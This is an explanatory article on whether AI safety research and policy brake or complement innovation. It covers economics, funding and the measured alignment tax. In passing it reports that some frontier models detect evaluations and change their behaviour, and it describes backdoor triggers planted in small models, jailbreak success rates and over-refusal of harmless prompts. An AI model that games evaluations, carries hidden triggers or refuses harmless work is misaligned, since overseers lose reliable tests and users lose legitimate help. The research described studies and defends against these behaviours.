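# AI safety research and innovation: brake or complement?

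## What the two framings claim

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Politicians, companies and researchers disagree about how this research and the laws that go with it affect innovation. In the brake framing, more safety means slower innovation. In the complement framing, safety work makes innovation faster or more valuable, so the two should grow together.

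US Vice President JD Vance expressed the brake framing at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris, on 11 February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported him as saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), his objections were to excessive regulation, which he warned "could kill a transformative industry", and to European laws on online content and privacy. Near the end, he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

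About ten weeks later, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should work on. Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that a trusted AI ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation" while avoiding a public backlash, and that safety research is a key part of building such an ecosystem.

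These statements are nearly compatible, though they sound like opposites. Vance was talking mostly about laws, while the Singapore group limited itself to technical research and excluded policy research. A government could fund every project on the Singapore list and repeal all its AI laws without ignoring either statement. Much of the wider dispute is also between nearly compatible positions, which is why the definitions matter.

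### What counts as AI safety

AI safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful acts such as cyberattacks. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety policy, which is separate from the research, consists of the laws, standards and public programmes that aim to reduce harm from AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capabilities are what a system can do, safely or not. Innovation is the development and spread of new AI systems and uses, a broad definition that can hide several disagreements.

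The scope of AI safety is disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for unintended failures and "security" for defence against deliberate attackers. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about thirty governments, includes malicious use under safety as well.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By that test, work on biased hiring software or privacy belongs to the field as fully as work on AI-assisted terrorism. They think many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but in practice the field often uses a narrower one.

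One narrower definition is that AI safety concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in how safety organisations describe themselves and in an earlier study, which described the field's members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Another is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. This second definition excludes proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether advanced AI would seek power, since neither uses an engineer's methods.

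Harding and Kirk-Giannini give both explanatory and practical arguments for the broad conception. Much of the field's core work, such as interpretability or training models on human preferences, applies to present systems as much as to future ones, so they argue that a concern with catastrophe cannot be what unites the field. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions from a language model also have the same cause, the text it was trained on. The practical argument is that funders and governments who adopt a narrow conception will pass over useful projects and exclude knowledgeable people. A critic could reply that a broad field would leave work on catastrophes short of resources. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such work would lose only its automatic priority and could still win funding on merit. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that funders can compare the harm from biased software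 today with the harm from a disaster that may never come, and much of the disagreement between the two communities is about that comparison.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not connect their conceptions of AI safety to innovation, but the choice between them affects who appears to oppose it. Suppose an engineer at a bank checks a lending model for racial bias, and an analyst wants governments to license the training of the largest models. If AI safety covers only catastrophic risk, only the analyst works in it, and the field looks like an effort to restrict the most advanced products. If it also includes the engineer's work, much of the field looks like quality control that companies have their own reasons to pay for. The broad conception doesn't always support the view that safety complements innovation, though. It also includes work on misinformation, and Vance spent part of his Paris speech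 attacking European rules on misinformation.

### Brake and complement

The brake framing is the claim that, other things equal, more safety work or more safety policy slows innovation. This leaves open whether the slowing is bad. People often go further and treat every gain for one side as a loss for the other. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, find this zero-sum view in mainstream discussion of AI policy and compare it with older disputes. After the US Congress tightened drug review in 1962, for instance, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful medicines from patients.

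The brake claim is also only one step in the usual argument for deregulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls that argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The argument requires that extra speed produce a lasting lead, that rules greatly hinder innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards make the country more secure. Abiri, a legal scholar, rejects all three premises. But someone could agree with Abiri that the lead wouldn't last and that racing wouldn't make the country more secure, concede that rules do slow AI, and still want the rules.

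In economics, two things are complements when more of one raises the return on adding more of the other. This can be true even if neither is free.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own. The company can buy a capability upgrade for $5 million a year and a safety programme (testing, monitoring, a way to halt the agent mid-task) for $3 million a year. The invented figures below show yearly revenue in millions of dollars.

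| | No safety programme | Safety programme | Revenue the programme adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Upgrade | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Revenue the upgrade adds | 4 | 9 | |

Without the safety programme, hospitals trust the stronger agent with very little, so the upgrade adds $4 million and isn't worth its price. With the programme it adds $9 million. Writing R(upgrade, safety) for revenue, with 1 for "bought" and 0 for "not bought", the test for complements is

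R(1,1) − R(0,1) > R(1,0) − R(0,0),

which here is 9 > 4. The programme still costs money, and a company that bought it alone would be $2 million worse off. Buying both leaves 20 − 5 − 3 = 12, against 10 for buying neither.

If the safety programme instead cost $7 million, buying both would leave only $8 million, so the company would buy neither. Safety and capability would still be complements, because the revenue figures would be the same. The complement framing can therefore be correct even if safety is expensive and companies don't pay for enough of it. To refute it, a critic has to show that safety work lowers the return on capability. For example, the safeguards might make the upgraded agent so slow, or so ready to refuse requests, that revenue with both came to $13 million. The upgrade would then add $2 million with the programme and $4 million without it, so safety would be a brake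 on the upgrade itself.

Advocates of the complement framing often claim more than economic complementarity requires. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a law under which every deployed frontier model would come with a small, open counterpart for outside researchers to study. The paper calls the choice between safety and innovation a "false dilemma" and predicts that the law would improve both at minimal cost. That claim depends on whether what researchers learn from the small model carries over to the large one.

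### Research or rules

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) lists problems for scientists and states that it is "not a policy document". Working on those problems takes researchers' time and grant money. In June 2026, by contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for binding regulation on the model of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. These rules would apply to every frontier developer, including those that disagree with them.

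Evidence about how safety regulation affects innovation is of little use for judging the effects of safety research, and vice versa. If compliance costs drive small firms out of a market, that is a reason to worry about the rule, but not to cut interpretability grants. Similarly, a safety technique that improves a product doesn't show that licensing is harmless.

However, research and rules affect each other. Compulsory testing is only as good as the tests, and Casper and colleagues report that some frontier models now recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A law that required unreliable tests would cause delay and do little for safety, so better research could make the same law less burdensome and more useful. Research also depends on rules. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods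 will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

### Invention, release or adoption

"Innovation" can mean building a new model, putting it on the market, or starting to use it in hospitals and firms. Safety measures can affect each differently. Under Amodei's proposal, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the government would act after a laboratory has built a model, blocking or reversing its release if it fails high safety standards.

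Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with adoption. They write that uncertainty about safety "is itself holding back adoption" and that research on making AI agents reliable is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Even if they are right, that doesn't mean such research speeds up the invention of the next model. Vance's Paris speech dealt with both invention and access. He credited light regulation for American investment in research and development, and complained that some firms block European users to avoid the cost of complying with privacy law.

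Suppose a required test delays a medical model's release by three months but persuades hospitals to adopt it a year earlier than they otherwise would. It would be correct to call the test a brake if we count releases, or a complement if we count patients treated with the model's help.

### Speed or direction

Safety work can also change which systems people build without much changing how fast they build them. Amodei's position is hard to classify as either for or against speed. According to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by the commentator saanyaojha, he wants stricter review of frontier models but faster review of the drugs and other science that AI makes possible, because approval may become the bottleneck once AI speeds up discovery.

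Some writers would define innovation to include only beneficial change. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) questions whether a technology that violates people's rights counts as innovation, and cites aviation as a precedent, where safety improved more than 1,000-fold as regulation tightened. This definition settles too much in advance, because if harmful products don't count as innovation, a rule that stops them cannot slow innovation, whatever it does to the industry. The aviation figure also measures only how safe flying became, not how quickly new aircraft appeared.

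Vance has himself asked for a change of direction. In September 2026 he told AI companies that if they could not undo what they had built, they should "build the defensive mechanism" against it, according to the Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*. He also complained that firms wanting protection from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not get the tools. Such tools count as AI safety work under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

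### Two camps behind the brake framing

Vance was responding to Amodei, who had just publicly called for slower AI development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft and from Google's Demis Hassabis. President Trump objected that slowing down would leave the United States behind China, according to Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), and Vance asked whether the companies' request for regulation was a "Trojan Horse".

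Both camps think government can slow frontier AI. One opposes safety policy because it would slow development, and the other supports it at least partly for the same reason. Better evidence that rules slow development would therefore not bring them closer to agreement, since each would cite it. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is and what rivals would do with the extra time. If evidence showed that rules make no difference to the pace, opponents would lose their main objection, and people who want a slowdown would need another way to get one.

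The same person can also use both framings. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Vance told students in Alabama that "superintelligence", the White House's approved term for artificial intelligence, "will be just fine" and will make people more prosperous so long as humans stay in control of it. The New Republic reported the speech in *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. Keeping humans in control is one of the main research areas on the Singapore list. If prosperity from AI depends on control, then research on control raises the return on building more capable AI. Vance's remark therefore implies that safety research is a complement, although he regards most regulation as a brake.

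## Why safety research is funded as a field of its own

If safety research makes capable AI more valuable, AI companies have a reason to pay for it, so it isn't obvious why foundations or governments should. The usual answer is that companies will fund some safety research, but less than would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

### Why companies buy too little

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the economics. Trout works for an AI insurer and wants a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but most of his argument about research would hold without such a law.

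Trout accepts that companies pay for some safety work. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which keeps cautious customers, such as banks, from using them for important tasks. A company that solved this problem would win those customers, so he has no doubt that developers invest heavily in solving it.

Companies have less incentive to fund safety research when rivals can use the results. Once a company publishes a better way to test models, its competitors can adopt the method without paying for the failed attempts behind it. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers, and Trout cites research that found them more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other kinds. Basic research also has large fixed costs. A company must pay them before it knows whether an idea works, and they are the same whether the result is used in one model or fifty.

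The worst harms would fall largely on outsiders. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have dealt with the developer, and the damage could exceed everything the company owned. Lawyers call a company that cannot cover the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Because a court cannot collect more than the company has, the company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

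Some invented numbers show how these problems combine. Suppose a project to detect deception in AI models costs $50 million. Each of five companies would gain $20 million from the results, and the public would gain $100 million in avoided harm. A company that paid alone would lose $30 million. Yet the five together would gain $100 million, twice the cost, and society as a whole would gain $200 million. If F is the cost, b the benefit to each of n companies and e the benefit to outsiders, a company acting alone pays only if b > F, but the project is worthwhile if

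nb + e > F.

The five companies could each pay $10 million, but each would gain even more if the other four paid and it just read the results.

Spillovers affect all AI research, so they can't justify favouring safety on their own. Rivals can copy a better training method, but companies still spend billions on capabilities because a stronger model can earn a great deal before others catch up. Research on rare catastrophes offers no such early profit, because a company that makes a disaster slightly less likely has little to show its customers. Competition for market share makes the expense even harder to justify.

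It is unclear how much safety research fits this description. Trout points out that much of it makes small improvements to established methods, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, which companies have refined extensively. Other researchers think that controlling much more capable systems will take scientific breakthroughs, and companies have less reason to fund research when the payoff is less certain.

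Trout's direct evidence of underinvestment is weaker than his theory. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said society should give safety research more or much more priority. When the examples of such research included biased AI decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This is reasonable, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, not what further research would achieve.

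The standard remedy is public grants, which Trout considers essential. He would add compulsory catastrophe insurance, provided by a single insurer or a mutual owned by the AI companies. The insurer would bear the whole industry's losses, so it would gain from research that no single company would pay for. He concedes that it wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its customers' existing products.

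### The size of the field

Three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The classifier put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in other categories, so the share would be higher under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. The count also excludes preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

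Few people work full time on AI safety. As of 2025, about 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates come from a tally of organisations and their staff, and they probably leave out many people who work on safety alongside other work.

The amount of money the field receives is harder to find out, but acknowledgments in the conference papers give some idea of where its philanthropic money comes from. The foundation Open Philanthropy appears in 120 of the safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in eight. These counts don't measure dollars, but they suggest that the field's philanthropic support comes largely from one source.

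Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Both figures are on the low side because Anthropic classified work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. In its draft prospectus, the company gave no total for safety research spending and described the returns on it as unclear, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported. The company also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

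In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. If half of that went to research, which is only an assumption, 6% of the research spending would be about $300 million a quarter.

A 94-to-6 split in compute doesn't show that safety research gets too little. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power per researcher than many safety projects do, so safety's share of compute probably understates its share of staff time. The figure also covers only one week at one company, Anthropic, which wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if there were coordination on slowing frontier development. More fundamentally, whether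 a field is underfunded depends on what the next dollar would achieve, so a field could have more money than good ideas at 6% or still be short at 40%.

### A third, a fifth, or some other share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in the journal Science for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, although that figure is a share of computing power, not budget, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. A fixed share is easy to remember and campaign for, but it is not based on how much good the money would do.

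In 2023, OpenAI had made a narrower promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024 it disbanded its "superalignment" team, which Trout describes as its only team working on how to control future superhuman systems. Even if OpenAI had fully kept the promise, the share of its computing power going to this work would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only computing power it already had. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the amount three years later.

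*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when a company shifts computing power to safety research from other uses. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. If it raises the safety share to 14.8% by taking computing power only from serving customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%, and no capability is delayed. Concentrating the safety work early, with the same loss to customers, lowers the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger.

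The 75% is an assumption of the scenario, not a forecast. But Gan's model shows that more safety research need not slow the invention of new AI models, even when computing power is scarce. Customers can receive less service instead.

### Jones's estimate

The economist Charles Jones tried to derive a figure from costs and benefits. He begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, then builds a model in which people give up some consumption each year to lower a one-time risk of extinction. When spending is fairly small, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, is approximately

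s ≈ φδv − 1/(ξT).

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. Jones lowers the multiple to about 120, because people will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future slightly. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, φδv is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate half the removable risk and the danger is ten years away, 1/(ξT) is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2. The formula then gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP a year.

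That is too much for the approximation to be reliable, because it understates how quickly the returns to spending diminish and how much more people mind each further cut in consumption. Jones's exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Changed to | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
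|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ) | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Removable fraction of the risk (φ) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Effect of a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |
| Future people who count | none | as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

The case for heavy spending depends on the risk and the effectiveness of spending not both being low. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero when φδv × ξT is below about 1. At the baseline, this product is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

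The weakest input is ξ. Jones lets it take any value from 0 to 0.99 with equal probability, which is an honest way to express ignorance but isn't evidence that the spending would reduce the risk. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, or more than $250 million for each of the 1,100 or so people in the field in 2025. Safety research couldn't absorb that much quickly, although Jones's figure covers anything that reduces the risk, not only research. His estimate is a good reason to think current spending is too low if the risk is near 1% and research can reduce it. It isn't precise enough to set a budget, and Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

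Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even with the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, and they call present underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which nobody can currently offer. It therefore doesn't justify spending 10% of consumption on research that might achieve little.

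### What rivals might share

Researchers also need to agree on what the money should buy, which was the purpose of the Singapore meeting in April 2025. In the document that came out of it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, divide technical safety research into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including tests for dangerous abilities and secure arrangements for outside auditors.
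- Development is about building trustworthy systems. Researchers specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify that it meets the specification.
- Control begins after a system is built. It includes monitoring AI systems, stepping in when they misbehave and preparing society for the changes they bring.

Song and colleagues argue that competing companies and countries can cooperate on parts of this agenda, which they call areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share information about aviation safety, because any crash damages confidence in flying. AI developers might share methods for evaluating risks, or agree on when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, since such work gives little competitive advantage and an accident would hurt them all.

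This is a good argument for sharing results, but it doesn't settle who pays for them. If a safety method gives its inventor little advantage over rivals, the inventor loses little by giving it away, but also had little reason to develop it in the first place.

The American nuclear industry shows that competitors can overcome this. Trout recounts that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other", because one company's failure could ruin the reputation of all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practice. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership. However, the owners had also shared a reputation before 1979, and they acted on it only after a serious accident.

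### Opening the research to outsiders

Another approach is to make safety research cheaper for people outside the large companies. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would make companies release a small "analog" of a large model within one to three months, under a licence that lets almost anyone study it. The small model would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the large one, and would learn from the same data and from the large model's outputs.

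Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, about 0.1% of their estimate for training a frontier model. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a large company could easily afford it.

The paper's best evidence that findings carry over to larger models comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. When they translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Another team moved vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, with effects close to those of vectors made for the larger model.

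These results are promising, but the models are small. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the same methods to work at 70 billion or even 700 billion parameters, mainly because models seem to represent concepts in similar ways as they grow. That may be true of simple traits such as toxicity, but it is less likely for behaviour that small models can't produce. For example, if only the frontier model can recognise that it is being tested, outsiders who study smaller models won't learn how to stop it from gaming the test.

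The proposal also leaves open who would pay the outsiders. Its authors all work at the AI company Martian. Businesses like Martian might do some of the research for commercial reasons, but academics would still need grants.

### A separate field or part of everyone's job

Giving safety its own teams and budgets has drawbacks. Engineers may come to treat safety as someone else's responsibility, while safety researchers may work on problems that never arise in real products. A separate programme is also easy to cut. OpenAI was able to end its superalignment effort by disbanding one team, a change of priorities at Open Philanthropy would affect much of the field, and publicly funded safety institutes depend on budgets that a new government can reduce.

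The conference papers offer little support for the worry about isolation. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses some links, but most of the growth clearly came from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. A separate field evidently hasn't kept other scientists away, and it may have given them problems to work on.

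Defenders of separate funding reply that no one funds work that is everyone's responsibility. The topics of the conference papers offer some support for this. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, both of which can help a company improve its products. Only nine were on how to use a model safely when it might be working against its users, and three were on biological risks. But conference papers are an imperfect guide, since some of these topics are new and researchers may keep sensitive findings about biology private.

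Integration also makes neglect harder to detect. Under Anthropic's accounting rule, a project that serves safety and capability equally counts as capability work. A company that built safety into every project could therefore report a safety share near zero, and outsiders couldn't easily distinguish it from a company that did no safety work. People notice when a company closes a safety team, but they probably won't notice if it quietly cuts the time its engineers spend on safety.

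Separate funding is easiest to justify for research on rare catastrophes, because the benefits go mostly to people outside the company that does it. Product engineers can handle work on reducing invented facts or making agents more reliable, because customers will pay for it. Interpretability is harder to classify. Companies have commercial reasons to understand their models, but they may stop once the product works well enough to sell, long before anyone could use the same methods to rule out a dangerous hidden goal.

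## What safety measures cost in performance, money and time

The claim that safety research slows innovation is easiest to test on a single model, because developers can compare the model before and after they make it safer. Researchers call any resulting loss the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. It has four parts: lower scores on ordinary tasks, refusals of harmless requests, extra computing for each answer, and staff time and delay before release.

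For ordinary tasks, researchers give the model the same tests before and after safety training and subtract. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes this as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. For refusals, they count how often the model turns down harmless requests, either in real traffic or in test questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They express extra computing as a percentage of what the unguarded model uses. Delay has no standard measure, because nobody can observe when a company would have released the same model without safeguards.

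The measured performance loss from a safety measure depends on the baseline. If the model without the measure helps with most harmful requests, a careful company couldn't sell it anyway, so its higher scores may not be a realistic comparison.

### Losses on ordinary tasks

In 2022 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on human preferences. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and further training rewarded answers that people would rank highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the resulting InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to use the unaligned model.

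A change in training removed most of the losses. During preference training, the researchers mixed in updates on text like GPT-3's original training data to preserve the model's earlier skills. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the affected tests, HellaSwag, but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before. A simpler remedy, penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, never fully restored the reading scores.

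Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), about 1.6% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3 itself. Much of the InstructGPT training was also meant to make the model more helpful, so not all of that computing should be attributed to safety.

The tax looked much larger in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. One set of examples had a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other, called SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

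| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short-refusal training | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain training | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Short-refusal training lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added, so a model given both would reason worse than it did before either. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the loss was almost entirely in performance.

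Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on two other models were mixed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, safety training with SafeChain lowered one model's accuracy by only one point, but it still answered 42% of harmful prompts, down from 51%. The other model lost eight points and became no safer. The safety training was also crude because it included no ordinary reasoning problems, although mixing in earlier training material had worked for InstructGPT.

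### Attempts to remove the reasoning loss

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that ordinary safety training changes far more of the model than it needs to. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If W is a grid of weights, the new grid is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B is a tall, narrow grid, A is a short, wide one, r is the width of B, and α sets the size of the correction. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, full training can adjust 16 million numbers independently. With r = 1, LoRA adjusts only 8,000.

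Training with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, was enough to teach refusal to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It made them about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with accuracy falling slightly on some tests and rising on others. However, the method did not work well on ordinary instruction-following models, and the researchers did not test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

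Performance may also fall because the training examples usually come from a different model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had the target model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original short refusals had cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten examples, accuracy was 48.7%, about three-quarters of the loss recovered, and the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the originals. With another set of safety examples, rewriting raised accuracy by only 3.4 points.

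Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each step, the training procedure calculates one adjustment that would make the model safer, s, and another that would make it reason better, r. If they conflict, it removes the part of s that works against r:

new s = s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] r.

Suppose a model had only two adjustable numbers, with a safety adjustment s = (2, −1) and a reasoning adjustment r = (0, 1). The safety adjustment would lower the second number, but improving reasoning requires raising it. The formula changes s to (2, 0), which removes the conflict and keeps the rest of the safety adjustment. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation assumes small steps.

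Safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. However, the share of harmless prompts it refused in three tests of over-caution rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.33%, but the matching safety scores suggest that the 64.8 average comes from the version that refused almost half of the harmless prompts. The test prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones, so the model would refuse harmless prompts less often in everyday use.

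Reviews of this research disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss and finds that a slight loss remains even after the fixes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the studies measure different things and recommends testing safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The SAVeR² results support that recommendation, because test scores alone would have missed most of the cost.

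### Readable reasoning and larger models

Developers can also give up some performance to keep a model's written reasoning readable, which helps people check it for signs of misbehaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured one version of this loss in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on, and a reward for sticking to one language prevented this. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. This is encouraging, but reasoning in a single language can still leave out what led to the answer, and the experiment did not measure how much performance would be lost by preventing that.

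Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the frontier ones. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews earlier work in which preference training hurt models below about 10 billion parameters but improved the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Canale, an independent researcher, also measured how much training it takes to correct particular faults as models grow. The model is

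B = aNᵏ,

where B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, N stands for the model's capability (its number of parameters, for instance), and a and k are constants that differ from fault to fault. If k is below 1, effort grows more slowly than capability. In a family of models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, k was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences. A tenfold increase in N would therefore leave the effort for false answers roughly unchanged and triple the effort for risky preferences.

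For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the estimated exponent was 0.89, which is too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The other two exponents seemed to rise towards 1 among the larger models, so the favourable trend might not continue. Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

### Computing and refusals in a working product

Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, leave the model unchanged and add a separate system to check its conversations. The classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and block the answer. The first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

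*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, an increase that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

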